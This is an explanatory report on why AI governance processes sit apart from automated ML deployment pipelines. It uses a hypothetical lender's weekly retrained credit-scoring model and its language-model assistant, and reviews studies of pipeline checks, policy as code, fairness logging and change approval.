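# Why AI governance sits outside DevOps and MLOps deployment pipelines, and what it would take to build it in

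## The deployment pipeline and what governance asks of it

AI governance is the rules, roles and decisions by which an organisation determines whether and how it may use an AI system, and who answers for the result. A deployment pipeline is the automated sequence of steps that takes a software change from a developer's commit (saving the change to the shared code) to live users. Both affect the release of a new version, but in practice they often have little contact. The practitioners' guide *MLOps and Model Governance* starts by observing that people tend to see them as separate processes.

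A hypothetical lender scores loan applications with a machine-learning model that uses income, existing debts and payment history to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. Every Sunday night the lender retrains this model on the latest repayment records. It also runs an assistant that searches an index of the lender's product terms and lending rules and uses an outside vendor's language model to explain decisions to applicants in plain words. Engineers operate both systems, and a risk committee governs them.

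### Where the pipeline came from

Companies used to have separate departments for writing software and running it. Leite, Rocha and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of DevOps Concepts and Challenges*, describe how each department had its own processes, tools and knowledge bases, usually with only a ticket system connecting them. Developers filed requests to deploy, and operations staff worked through them by hand. Developers kept trying to release new versions, while operators, who were responsible for stability, tried to hold them back. This was meant to keep live software stable, but it also caused long delays and led the departments to blame each other when something broke.

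In response, DevOps gave developers and operators one shared, automated process to build, test, release and run the software. Leite and colleagues date the name to 2008, while the textbook chapter *ML Operations* dates it to 2009. The pipeline is slightly older. In *Patterns*, Jez Humble traces it to projects at the consultancy ThoughtWorks, where a first release to production had taken a whole weekend. In 2005, the team on the original project cut deployment to less than an hour by scripting every step. Each change now set off a build and a few minutes of automated tests. If those failed, the team fixed the problem before anyone added more work. If they passed, a more thorough stage began.

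Engineers call this automation CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. Continuous integration means merging, building and testing every change as it arrives. Continuous delivery means keeping the software in a state where somebody could release it at any time by pressing a button. *Continuous Delivery* (2013) distinguishes this from continuous deployment, where every version that passes its tests goes live automatically. The difference is important for governance because under continuous delivery a person can still refuse a release.

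MLOps extends DevOps to machine learning. Ordinary software changes when someone edits the code, but a model also changes when its data change, and its quality can decline without any error message. So engineers version, test and monitor data and models as well as code. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, describes continuous training, the automatic retraining and redeployment of models, as an activity that conventional software lacks. MLOps also involves more kinds of people. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues, 2024) found that software engineers, data scientists, data engineers and IT staff have to work together despite different vocabularies and habits.

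### One Sunday's model

The lender's pipeline follows the steps that *Practitioners guide to MLOps* (Salama, Kazmierczak and Schut, 2021), a Google white paper, treats as typical. A timer starts the run. Software pulls the newest repayment records and compares them with a stored description of which columns should exist, what values they may hold and how those values are usually distributed. It outputs a dataset ready for training and a list of anomalies. Google Cloud treats a marked shift in the values, such as a drop in applicants' incomes since the spring, as a reason to retrain, because the patterns have changed. If a column has vanished, the advice is to stop the run so that the data scientists can investigate. The software can therefore halt the run at this step, and the data scientists decide when it resumes.

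Training takes the checked data, a particular version of the training code and its settings, and produces a candidate model. An engineer can cancel the job, but this stage doesn't test whether the model is any good.

Evaluation takes the candidate model, test data it has not seen, and the recorded results of the model now in use, and produces a set of scores and a verdict. Google Cloud tells engineers to confirm that the candidate beats the current model and performs consistently across segments of the data, since a better average can hide large differences between regions. Salama and colleagues call the data check and this model check the "gatekeepers" of the process, because nobody is watching an automated run.

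A gate is a point in the pipeline where a change must meet stated conditions before it moves on. Its usefulness depends on what happens when a check fails. Failing a blocking check stops the release, while failing an advisory check only produces a report. The lender uses both kinds at evaluation. If the candidate predicts defaults less accurately than the current model, the run ends. If the gap in approval rates between younger and older applicants exceeds a set limit, the pipeline logs a warning and continues.

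A candidate that gets through the earlier stages enters the model registry, a catalogue that stores each model version with its status, such as "candidate" or "production". The registry stores the model with data about how the run produced it and assigns a version number. A person or a script can then promote that version. Salama and colleagues place review and approval here, and they want reviewers to weigh legal, privacy, reputational and ethical concerns as well as financial ones. They also accept that an organisation may automate the whole approval. The lender has done so with a script that promotes any candidate that has passed its blocking checks. Only the machine-learning engineers, who own the registry, can hold a version back.

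The new version then takes over in stages. In a shadow release, it scores real applications without anyone using its answers, and in a canary release, it decides a small share of them. The lender sends 5% of applications to the new model on Monday and the rest by Wednesday if the metrics look normal. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes a setup in which monitored metrics act as gates at this stage and trigger either promotion or a return to the old version. An on-call engineer can also halt the rollout by hand. Two days of live traffic are enough to measure response times, error rates and approval rates, but not to check whether the model is right about defaults, because borrowers take months to default.

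Monitoring continues after full release. Software samples live requests and answers, compares them with the training data, and alerts the model's owners by email or chat. It mainly checks for drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between its inputs and the right answers. The owners can then investigate or start another retraining.

If something has gone wrong, engineers can roll back to the previous model. This requires only a pointer to that model, which the run's records contain, and an engineer with permission to switch. The old model then assesses the next applicant, but rollback does nothing for people the withdrawn version has already refused.

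In a normal week, then, no person has to act. At the most automated level in Google Cloud's guide, a person still makes the final production deployment of new pipeline code, but the models that code produces can be deployed automatically. The assistant doesn't go through these steps. Its behaviour depends on the vendor's model, the written instructions from the lender's engineers (the prompt) and the document index, and engineers can rewrite the prompt or rebuild the index without training anything.

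### The governance process for the same model

*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) describes AI governance as an hourglass. Laws, ethical principles and stakeholder pressure enter at the top. In the narrow middle, management turns them into a strategy, a set of values and a risk tolerance. At the bottom, these become tasks for particular systems, such as registering the system, assessing its impacts and approving its algorithms. The researchers tested the model with a large Finnish financial company. A pipeline like the lender's already does several of the bottom-layer tasks, including version control and performance monitoring, so governance and deployment overlap a good deal on paper.

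At the lender they hardly touch. Its governance process has five steps:

| Step | What the lender settles | When | Where the result sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | How much harm the system could do, and so how much scrutiny it gets | Once, at the start of the project | Inventory spreadsheet |
| Impact assessment | Who could suffer from errors or bias, and what would limit the damage | Once, before first release | Questionnaire |
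| Approval | Whether the system may go live | Quarterly committee meeting | Minutes |
| Documentation | Purpose, data, known limits, owner | Before approval, with later edits by hand | Shared folder |
| Periodic review | Whether the approval still holds | Once a year | Review memo |

The lender's scoring model and its assistant can already face different rules because of how they are classified. The EU's AI Act classes creditworthiness assessment as high-risk, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main duties for that class now start on 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026. A large American bank would look first to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management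 Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, that guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative ones, so it would apply to the scoring model but not the assistant.

Governance and deployment differ more in their schedules than in their rules. The pipeline can release 13 scoring models between committee meetings and 52 between annual reviews, all under the approval that the committee gave the first. This can be reasonable, because the committee approved a purpose and a method, and both may well stay the same through a year of retraining. But the committee has no routine way to check that they have. Its members work in a spreadsheet, a questionnaire and a folder of memos, while the engineers work in a code repository and a registry. A model's version number appears in the committee's papers only if somebody types it there.

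### Four tests of detachment

Detached oversight is governance that neither receives the pipeline's data automatically nor has the power to stop or reverse a release through the pipeline. Two tests, data and power, therefore determine whether governance is connected to the pipeline. If it is, two more tests, coverage and evidence, measure how far the connection reaches.

The four are worth keeping apart because a system can easily pass one and fail another. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of mechanisms for responsible AI and finds that most of the mechanisms detect, document or govern an isolated part of a model's lifecycle. They rarely connect live signals, records of a model's origin, human accountability and compliance evidence. Many of the studies propose architectures or prototypes, so the finding is better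 evidence about research designs than about what companies run.

A pipeline passes the data test if results reach the people who govern without anyone having to decide to send them. The lender's pipeline fails because a data scientist chooses the figures for the slides at each quarterly meeting, and the warning about younger applicants stays in a log that no committee member can open.

Power means the ability to block or reverse a release through the pipeline. The lender's committee lacks that ability. It could vote to withdraw the scoring model, but it would then have to ask an engineer to do it, and the Sunday run would go ahead as usual until the engineer acted. Giving the committee a live dashboard would change its result on data but not its result on power.

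The standard for coverage is that governance reaches every change that alters a system's behaviour. The committee approved the scoring model and the assistant as they stood at launch. Since then, staff may have moved the cut-off score below which the lender refuses an application, reworded the assistant's prompt or rebuilt its index. None of these is a new model, and none goes to the committee. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a similar, hypothetical case. A credit-advice chatbot passes its assessment at launch. Three weeks later the team rebuilds the document index, and the rate of made-up answers to questions in its field rises from 4% to 9%. No reassessment follows, because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) have not changed. Nothing in the lender's process would prevent the same failure.

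The evidence test concerns where the proof comes from. An evidence record is a machine-readable record, made by the pipeline, of what it checked, on which version, with what result and on whose authority. The lender's pipeline already produces most of one. Google Cloud's list of what to store for each run includes component versions, times, settings, evaluation scores and the identity of whoever or whatever executed the run, but it has no entry for an approver. The committee's file instead holds a description that a data scientist wrote in the month of launch. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that such documents are meant to communicate and were not designed to block a release. But where policy has no link to operational records, compliance depends largely on documents, a pattern that *Traccia* (2026) describes as recurring in the literature. If an applicant's lawyer wanted to know which checks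 last Sunday's model had passed, the committee would have to ask the engineers, who could look it up.

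## How often governance checks are found in pipelines

The lender is hypothetical, so it can't show how common detached oversight is. The most detailed counts come from open-source projects, because their code and pipeline files are public. The evidence on companies comes mostly from surveys about policies and job titles. A count of blocking governance checks inside regulated firms would be better than either, but the available studies don't provide one.

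### Checks in the release workflow

Many machine-learning teams use an MLOps framework, a software package that tracks training runs, defines pipelines, tests models or deploys them. In *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026) studied 969 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that used at least one of eight such frameworks. They searched each project's code for calls to the frameworks, then searched its GitHub workflows, the files that list the automated steps GitHub should run, for instance whenever somebody changes the code. Only 24 projects (2.5%) had a workflow that ran a framework's own command or a script that imported the framework.

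| Framework | Main use | Projects using it | Projects running it in a GitHub workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandb | Tracking training runs | 447 | 2 |
| MLflow | Tracking training runs, model registry | 400 | 8 |
| Prefect | Defining and running pipelines | 79 | 10 |
| Evidently AI | Testing and monitoring data and models | 23 | 1 |
| BentoML | Deploying models | 22 | 1 |
| Metaflow | Defining and running pipelines | 18 | 0 |
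| Kedro | Defining and running pipelines | 15 | 2 |
| Deepchecks | Testing data and models | 5 | 0 |

A workflow that runs a framework does not necessarily run a governance check. Of the 68 workflow steps the researchers found, 43 only started a process that the framework manages, such as running a pipeline or preparing a deployment. One of the MLflow projects had a step that used a script to move a model version to "Production", much as the lender does. Only one of the projects used either of the two frameworks built for testing, Evidently AI and Deepchecks, and its workflow ran a script that looked for drift in the input data.

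The method would miss a fairness test written in ordinary Python without any of the eight frameworks, or any check in a pipeline that doesn't use GitHub workflows. The study also left out commercial tools. So the 2.5% figure measures how often the eight frameworks run in GitHub workflows, and the true share of projects with some automated model check could be much higher.

A review of responsible-AI mechanisms by Nirujan and colleagues gives the size of this study as 53,925 repositories, but that figure counts all the projects on the raw list of those depending on the eight frameworks. Zampetti and colleagues then removed tutorials, projects with fewer than 10 stars (a rough sign of popularity on GitHub), and anything not written in Python.

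They also recorded which features teams used. With MLflow, 189 projects used features for training and 9 used features for validation, which means testing the trained model. With Wandb, the figures were 388 and 20. Many teams probably test their models with other software and use MLflow or Wandb mainly to track training, since validation was much more common in pipelines that teams had defined step by step. Among Kedro projects, 10 had a training step and 7 had a validation step. For Prefect, the figures were 21 and 11.

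The study lists 406 projects as using Wandb's monitoring feature, but they mostly used it to watch experiments rather than live systems. In contrast, 21 of the 23 Evidently AI projects used that tool to monitor live systems.

### What gets into the logs

A check that doesn't stop a release can still be useful to governance if its result is recorded where an auditor can find it. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers log in 85 GitHub projects. Each project used at least one of 20 responsible-AI libraries, which are packages for measuring bias, protecting personal data, explaining predictions or securing computations. Because the developers already had a relevant tool installed, their logs were a good place to look for fairness results.

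The researchers found 2,937 relevant logging statements (lines of code that write something to a log) and classified a random sample of 340:

| What the statement recorded | Statements |
|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages | 249 |
| Training settings | 48 |
| Model performance, such as accuracy | 17 |
| Model weights | 15 |
| Unclear | 11 |

None of the 340 randomly sampled statements recorded a measure of fairness, privacy or explainability. There could be a few among the other 2,597, but they must be rare. If even 1% of all the statements had recorded such a measure, the sample would very probably have included at least one. The study counted only statements made through logging libraries, so it would have missed fairness results that a project wrote to a spreadsheet or a chart.

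By this measure the lender is ahead of the sample, because its pipeline at least logs the warning about younger applicants.

Of 5,733 calls to the libraries, 5,120 concerned privacy and only 118 concerned fairness. Counting calls exaggerates the difference, though, because a few projects can make thousands of them. Forty-seven projects used explanation tools, 26 used privacy tools, 14 used fairness tools and 3 used security tools. Explanation tools are also useful for ordinary debugging, so their popularity is weak evidence of interest in governance. The researchers separately read 382 issue reports, drawn at random from a wider set of machine-learning projects, and found that 31 discussed a responsible-AI principle, including seven about fairness.

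Foalem and colleagues also emailed 2,735 contributors to the 85 projects and got 22 replies. All but one agreed that logging for fairness was vital to an audit. Twenty said they considered, documented or logged performance measures such as accuracy, but nobody said the same of individual fairness, which is whether a model treats similar people similarly. Because only 0.8% of contributors replied and more than half of the respondents were researchers, these answers are better read as anecdotes than as estimates.

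### What policy as code covers

Policy as code, meaning machine-readable rules that a policy engine evaluates automatically, is probably the closest thing in common use to an automated governance gate. A typical rule forbids containers (packaged programs) from outside the organisation's own store. The engine checks each new container against the rule and, if it finds a violation, blocks the deployment and reports the reason.

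Two studies have examined what such rules govern. Opdebeeck, Alfadel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy as Code Adoption, Purpose, and Maintenance*, collected 10,560 policy files from 499 open-source repositories. They sorted 3,957 policy descriptions from a sample of these files into 12 categories, based on what each policy governed. Of the policies they could classify, 40% governed cloud resources, 25% containers and virtual machines, and 11% security. The other nine categories were system monitoring, software development, databases, networking, scheduled jobs, configuration scripts, the policies' own metadata, intellectual property and spending.

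No category in the taxonomy by Opdebeeck and colleagues concerns how a model behaves. They name AI models as an area outside the taxonomy that new tools could cover. The closest rule to release governance is in the software-development category and requires two people to approve a code change. A lender could use that rule for its training code, but it wouldn't apply to a model that the same code retrains on Sunday night.

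The researchers couldn't classify 1,706 of the descriptions because the wording was too vague, sometimes just "check", and these could include a rule about a model. But they created separate categories for intellectual property and spending, which each have a share of 0.04%, or one policy. A clearly described rule about a model's accuracy or fairness would probably have got a category too.

Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, reached a similar result with 399 repositories. A language model proposed labels for 373 policy files, and two researchers checked and revised the labels. Of the five resulting categories, security accounted for 65.4% of policies and compliance for 21.3%, and workflow automation, deployment and cost made up the rest. Again, no category covers model behaviour. Compliance here means matters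 like whether a container carries a required label or a service has logging switched on.

Part of the explanation is that few of these repositories involved machine learning. Only six were MLOps projects and one was an AI research project, while 147 were tutorials, demonstrations or other documentation. The result therefore shows that policy as code is rarely used in machine learning, but not what rules machine-learning teams would write if they adopted it. The two studies may well have included some of the same files, since five of the nine policy tools in each are the same and both teams searched GitHub in spring 2025.

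The technology doesn't seem to require this narrow use. A general-purpose policy engine evaluates structured data, which can be a file of fairness scores as well as a description of a server. The blocking mechanism is also in routine use. Opdebeeck and colleagues looked at how 70 of the repositories they studied enforced policies. In 24, the system that runs the containers checked each deployment request and could reject it. In 15, a continuous-integration pipeline checked code changes. In 16, a person had to run the check or build it into a pipeline, which is weak for governance because somebody has to remember. Some repositories used more than one method.

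Developers also tend to change the rules and the software together. Commits that altered a policy changed a median of about 8 lines in policy files and 148 lines in other files. This makes it easier to keep rules up to date, but for a lender it would raise the question of whether engineers should be free to loosen a rule that might block their release as part of the same change.

### Designs that few people have tried in production

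Researchers have proposed many ways to fill the gap. In the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, deployment and monitoring get the most attention of any stage in a model's life. Their map of the field has 34 entries for deployment and 30 for monitoring, compared with one for data labelling. Academic work therefore concentrates on roughly the part of the pipeline where Zampetti and colleagues found little in use.

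Some of the designs are conceptual frameworks or prototypes. Others have been tested in benchmark experiments, case studies or studies with practitioners, and a smaller number have been evaluated in deployment. Few have a long record in production. Nirujan and colleagues also found relatively little coverage of human oversight. Researchers often accept that people should review an AI system, but they less often specify who is responsible or how that person's decision enters the production workflow, a weakness the lender's committee shares.

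Two of the review's authors screened 2,131 titles and abstracts, then read 455 papers in full. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.43 for the titles and abstracts and only 0.28 for the full papers. Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The two reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion, but another pair using the same criteria could easily have chosen a different 44 studies, so small differences in how often a topic appears in the review don't mean much.

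The finding about production use seems more reliable. The reviewers prioritized studies with more mature evaluations, which should have made production trials look more common than they are, but they still found few. However, the review doesn't independently confirm the repository evidence. Its 44 studies include the work on MLOps frameworks, the logging study and the larger of the two policy studies, so citing it alongside them would count the same evidence twice.

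### What companies report about themselves

Surveys give a more encouraging picture of companies, but they measure something else. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist. The report's company figures draw on a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises businesses on AI and so has some stake in the findings.

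IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, cites figures showing that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, and that the number of dedicated AI governance roles grew by 17% over a year. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* reports that 36% of surveyed organisations cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as an influence on their practice, and 33% cite the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

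The survey also has a maturity scale, which is a closer measure of whether policies affect daily work. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a company at level 1 has developed basic practices, and one at level 2 is integrating them into the organisation. At level 3 all the necessary practices are in place, and at level 4 they are comprehensive and fully operational. Companies' self-reported scores averaged 2.3 globally in 2025, up from 2 the year before, which suggests that most are still integrating their practices.

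Even a high score wouldn't show that governance is part of the pipeline. The lender would be among the 89% of businesses with responsible-AI policies, and an employee could honestly place it at level 2 or even 3, although its oversight is detached from the pipeline. It would be more useful to survey businesses on how many releases a governance check had blocked in the past year and who had the authority to override it.

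### Whether open source resembles a regulated lender

Open-source repositories probably understate what regulated firms do. Many of the projects never make decisions about people. A hobby project that classifies film reviews, for example, has little use for a check on approval rates by age. Under 3% of the entries on the raw list of framework users remained after filtering, and Zampetti and colleagues take this as a sign that people mostly use the frameworks in tutorials, personal examples and small research projects. They suggest that testing tools may be rare because few open-source machine-learning projects reach the stage of needing them.

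Regulated firms also have duties that volunteers don't, and they may meet them with commercial software or private code that outside researchers can't search. Banks commonly have a separate team test a model before anyone uses it. That testing can be thorough and leave no trace in a pipeline. The bank's models would then be safer than the repository figures suggest, but the oversight could still be separate from the pipeline. Opdebeeck and colleagues also expect the mix of policies to differ, with rules on spending and intellectual property more common inside companies. Foalem and colleagues likewise urge caution about applying the results of their study of policy files to industry.

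Hardly any of these measurements apply to the lender's assistant. Zampetti and colleagues excluded frameworks that deal only with narrow aspects of language models, such as testing them, and neither policy study found a category of rules about prompts or document indexes. The counts are more relevant to systems like the scoring model.

The repositories may also make company practice look better than it is. The researchers picked active and reasonably popular projects, and the logging study further limited its sample to those with a responsible-AI library. An ordinary company codebase may be less well kept. Open-source projects rarely have a separate risk department, so a maintainer who wants a fairness check can usually write one and add it to the workflow. At the lender, the risk committee wants the check, but only the engineers can add it. A company could therefore employ far more governance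 staff than any open-source project and still have fewer governance checks in its pipeline.

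## Why the people who govern are separate from the people who release

The engineers who could add the committee's checks to the lender's pipeline have little reason to do so. Much of the separation between governance and release follows from how departments grew and what managers reward. But the independence of the people who check models is deliberate, and there are good arguments for it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who build or oversee AI in companies. Responsible AI is the usual name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Of these studies, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments. If more than 120 papers mention the same obstacle, it is probably real, but that doesn't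 show that removing it would change what companies release.

Most of the studies covered predictive rather than generative models, so the findings apply better to the lender's scoring model than to its assistant. Deng and colleagues list AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic among the places researchers still need to study, so the findings are also little guide to how such laboratories decide on releases.

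### Separate managers and separate tools

DevOps gave developers and operators a shared process but left out risk, legal and compliance staff. At the lender, the engineers report to the head of technology and the committee reports to the chief risk officer. Their first common manager is the chief executive, and most people wouldn't escalate a dispute about one Sunday's model that far.

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. The engineers came from different companies and worked on systems such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and financial models. Many released models in stages to a growing share of users, and reviewed them by hand before authorising each new stage. They asked product managers and domain experts for feedback along the way, and kept in touch through chat and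 ticketing systems.

These releases involve more human judgment than the lender's, and they already include a step where someone can refuse the release, though that person is an engineer. The researchers interviewed only engineers, so the study can't show what compliance staff were doing. But it suggests that a company could often bring governance into a release by adding a person to an existing step.

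Setting up a formal body doesn't necessarily connect the two groups. The lender has a committee, but it still learns about releases from slides. Deng and colleagues describe algorithm review boards, which examine a company's AI systems, as still fairly rare. Where they exist, they often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development workflow. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report more steering committees and oversight boards with members from several departments, so contact between the two groups is probably increasing.

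### Requirements without an owner

The lender's warning about younger applicants began with a decision by the committee. A data scientist turned that decision into a numerical limit, and an engineer maintains the code that checks it. But nobody has the job of responding to the warning, so when it appears, the committee, the data scientist and the engineer can each reasonably assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

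In *HAIF* (2026), Bara argues that the standard frameworks leave this gap open. A governance framework may require human oversight of a high-risk system without specifying who provides it, how much time it takes, what the reviewer looks for or how to handle exceptions. MLOps covers the model's technical performance, but not who reviews its output or is accountable for it. Bara's argument is conceptual and not based on field data, and a company can always assign these responsibilities itself. Still, the complaints that Deng and colleagues found include unclear ownership of documentation.

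Ownership is harder to assign when part of the system belongs to another company. Deng and colleagues borrow the term "accountability horizon" for a company's limited view of its suppliers' decisions. The lender has this limited view of its assistant, because the vendor can change the language model without the lender's engineers committing anything.

Most of the financial firms sampled by the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, did not effectively track changes by third parties. The FCA's review, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), covered more than a million technology changes that the firms made in 2019. Third-party failures accounted for 18% of all incidents that regulated firms reported that year, and 22% of those failures came from a change at the third party.

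### Speed brings rewards and oversight brings delay

More than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe small teams that must meet deadlines set by product managers, which leaves time only for superficial checks. Leaders push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees avoid the work because other projects have more resources, and start-ups struggle most to find time for it.

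This can happen without anyone being careless, as the lender's case shows. An engineer who gets Sunday's model fully live by Wednesday has met a target. If the same engineer holds the model back for three weeks to investigate the gap between age groups, three releases slip. The engineer has nothing to show for the delay if the gap turns out to be harmless, and if it turns out to be serious, the benefit goes to applicants who never learn that the lender nearly refused them.

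Incentives can change, though. Some companies have made good documentation part of employees' performance targets. Practitioners also told researchers that they could get resources by pointing to a customer's request or to a regulation, sometimes one not yet in force.

That should help a lender, since finance is already heavily regulated. But in the few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare that examined the question, organisations often formally required fairness testing and rarely provided systematic support or people who knew how to do it. A company may well respond to a rule by updating its paperwork before it funds the work.

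### Missing expertise on both sides

Engineers with access to fairness software often don't know what its numbers mean. In studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, but a model can still pick up the same pattern through other variables. Others ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair.

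Practitioners often missed the distinction between disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares approval rates between groups, while equal opportunity compares those rates only among people who would repay. Suppose 80% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones would repay, and a perfect model approves exactly those people. The approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, but the gap in equal opportunity is zero. Which result matters is a question of law and policy, so an engineer shouldn't settle it alone, but committee members can't settle it either unless they know the distinction.

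Governance staff trained in law, ethics or design struggled to turn policies into instructions engineers could follow. Many product managers and compliance professionals felt unprepared to do this, and some underestimated how much work a fairness test takes. Generative AI seems to have made this worse. Policy officers and designers found it more opaque than earlier models, and a fair answer is hard to define when a system can write almost anything. The lender's committee could ask for the scoring model's approval rates by age, but there is no equally obvious number for the assistant.

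Many of the papers recommend training, which would probably help. More recent work also recommends reports and templates that both groups can read, because training each group separately doesn't give them a common language.

### Developers who think the rules don't apply to them

Research on responsible AI tends to attract participants who already care about it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people who don't, at a technology organisation with a dedicated governance team. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four sessions in which a member of the governance team worked with a data scientist. They also held two informal conversations and five interviews. The observation totalled about 22 hours.

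The governance team followed most of the standard advice. It wrote templates with step-by-step instructions, ran training and coached people individually, but the project teams mostly ignored it. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her current task. Another developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory. One team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

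Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Stories about biased AI usually concern gender or race, so developers whose data contain neither conclude that they don't need to worry about bias. The lender's engineers could easily make the same mistake. Their model doesn't use age, but it does use payment history, which younger people have had less time to build. The model can therefore still treat them differently.

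The researchers studied a single organisation and saw meetings rather than everyday work. They couldn't record anything, so the findings depend on their notes. But they watched what people did with the templates, which is more reliable than asking them. Developers had generous support, but they saw little connection to their work and could skip the forms. This counts against the idea that governance fails mainly because the tools are poor or the governance staff don't try hard enough.

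A blocking check would prevent teams from skipping governance steps. It wouldn't necessarily make them think, since a team that fills in a form to satisfy a client can also fill one in to pass a pipeline check.

The researchers then tried to change developers' attitudes by using a language model to write stories about unexpected harm from each participant's own system. In their sample story, a company's software schedules lift repairs according to use, and neglects the one lift that a disabled employee depends on. The study had 29 participants, most of whom were not advocates of responsible AI. Those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read plainer ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. So developers' indifference can change, but the study measured only reflection during a session, not whether anyone later built a check or held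 back a release.

### Twenty changes and one meeting

Even a well-informed, well-funded committee would struggle to keep up with frequent releases. If a team releases ten times a week and the committee meets every two weeks, 20 changes will be waiting at each meeting. In a two-hour meeting, each change would get six minutes. The committee can delay the changes, batch them or exempt some.

If changes arrive evenly and must wait for a committee that meets every two weeks, the average wait is a week. That is a nuisance for a new button on a website, but it defeats the purpose of frequent retraining. If the lender's committee met that often and had to approve each Sunday's model, two models would be waiting at each meeting, one of them already out of date, so half of the retraining would be wasted. The committee actually meets once a quarter, and at that rate 12 of every 13 models would never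 go live.

Batching means releasing all 20 changes together after the meeting. In the FCA's sample, 1.6% of changes caused an incident. If each change carries that risk independently, a batch of 20 has about a 28% chance of containing at least one bad change. Releasing them one at a time would produce the same expected number of bad changes. But when a batch breaks something, the engineers have 20 possible causes to check instead of one, and rolling back the batch also removes the changes that worked.

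Exempting changes from approval keeps releases moving, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which changes are exempt. The lender exempts changes to existing systems by default, because its committee approves only new ones.

Some exemption is sensible. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a long-running research programme on software delivery, lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake and recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. But technical size is a poor measure of harm. Moving the cut-off score takes one line of code and could lead the lender to refuse thousands more people.

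### What outside approval does for reliability

DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps* report also examined whether approval by outsiders makes releases safer. Organisations that required approval by a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes to live systems, delivered software more slowly. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review went with a lower change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a fault. Its explanation is that slow approval leads to larger, less frequent releases, which are riskier.

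The 2018 book *Accelerate*, from the same research programme, reported a similar pattern, according to sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

These are correlations from surveys, and the cause could run the other way. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals. If unreliable companies are the ones that set up boards, the comparison will make boards look less useful than they are and could hide a real reduction in failures.

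In later FCA data on actual changes, advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none in 2019. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, more than twice the overall rate. Major changes are harder to begin with, and teams may fix the obvious problems before they face a board, so these figures don't prove that the boards were useless. But the FCA suggested that many boards might be coordinating changes rather than testing them.

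The same review found fewer problems at firms with smaller, more frequent releases and at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. These are also correlations, but they fit poorly with the idea that a firm must choose between speed and governance. Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly reports that effective change management correlated strongly with system availability, while sending every change to a board regardless of risk did not correlate with better availability, business results or failure rates.

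However, all of this research measures faults and delays in software. A scoring model that unfairly refuses younger applicants can run without errors, and its release would count as a success by these measures. The findings are a good reason to doubt that a meeting will catch technical faults, but much weaker evidence about whether a committee can catch an unfair or unlawful use of a model. DORA keeps a role for boards in decisions that weigh speed against business risk, which is closer to what an AI risk committee does.

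### The case for separation

Bank regulators have the most developed argument for separating the people who check models from those who build them. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set it out in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence.

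The roles are separate mainly because of incentives. Someone who has spent months on a model wants it to pass. Its users aren't neutral either, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The regulators therefore recommended that models should generally be validated by people who neither build nor use them and have no stake in the verdict. Developers are an important source of information, but not an objective one. Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to senior managers. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until somebody fixes them.

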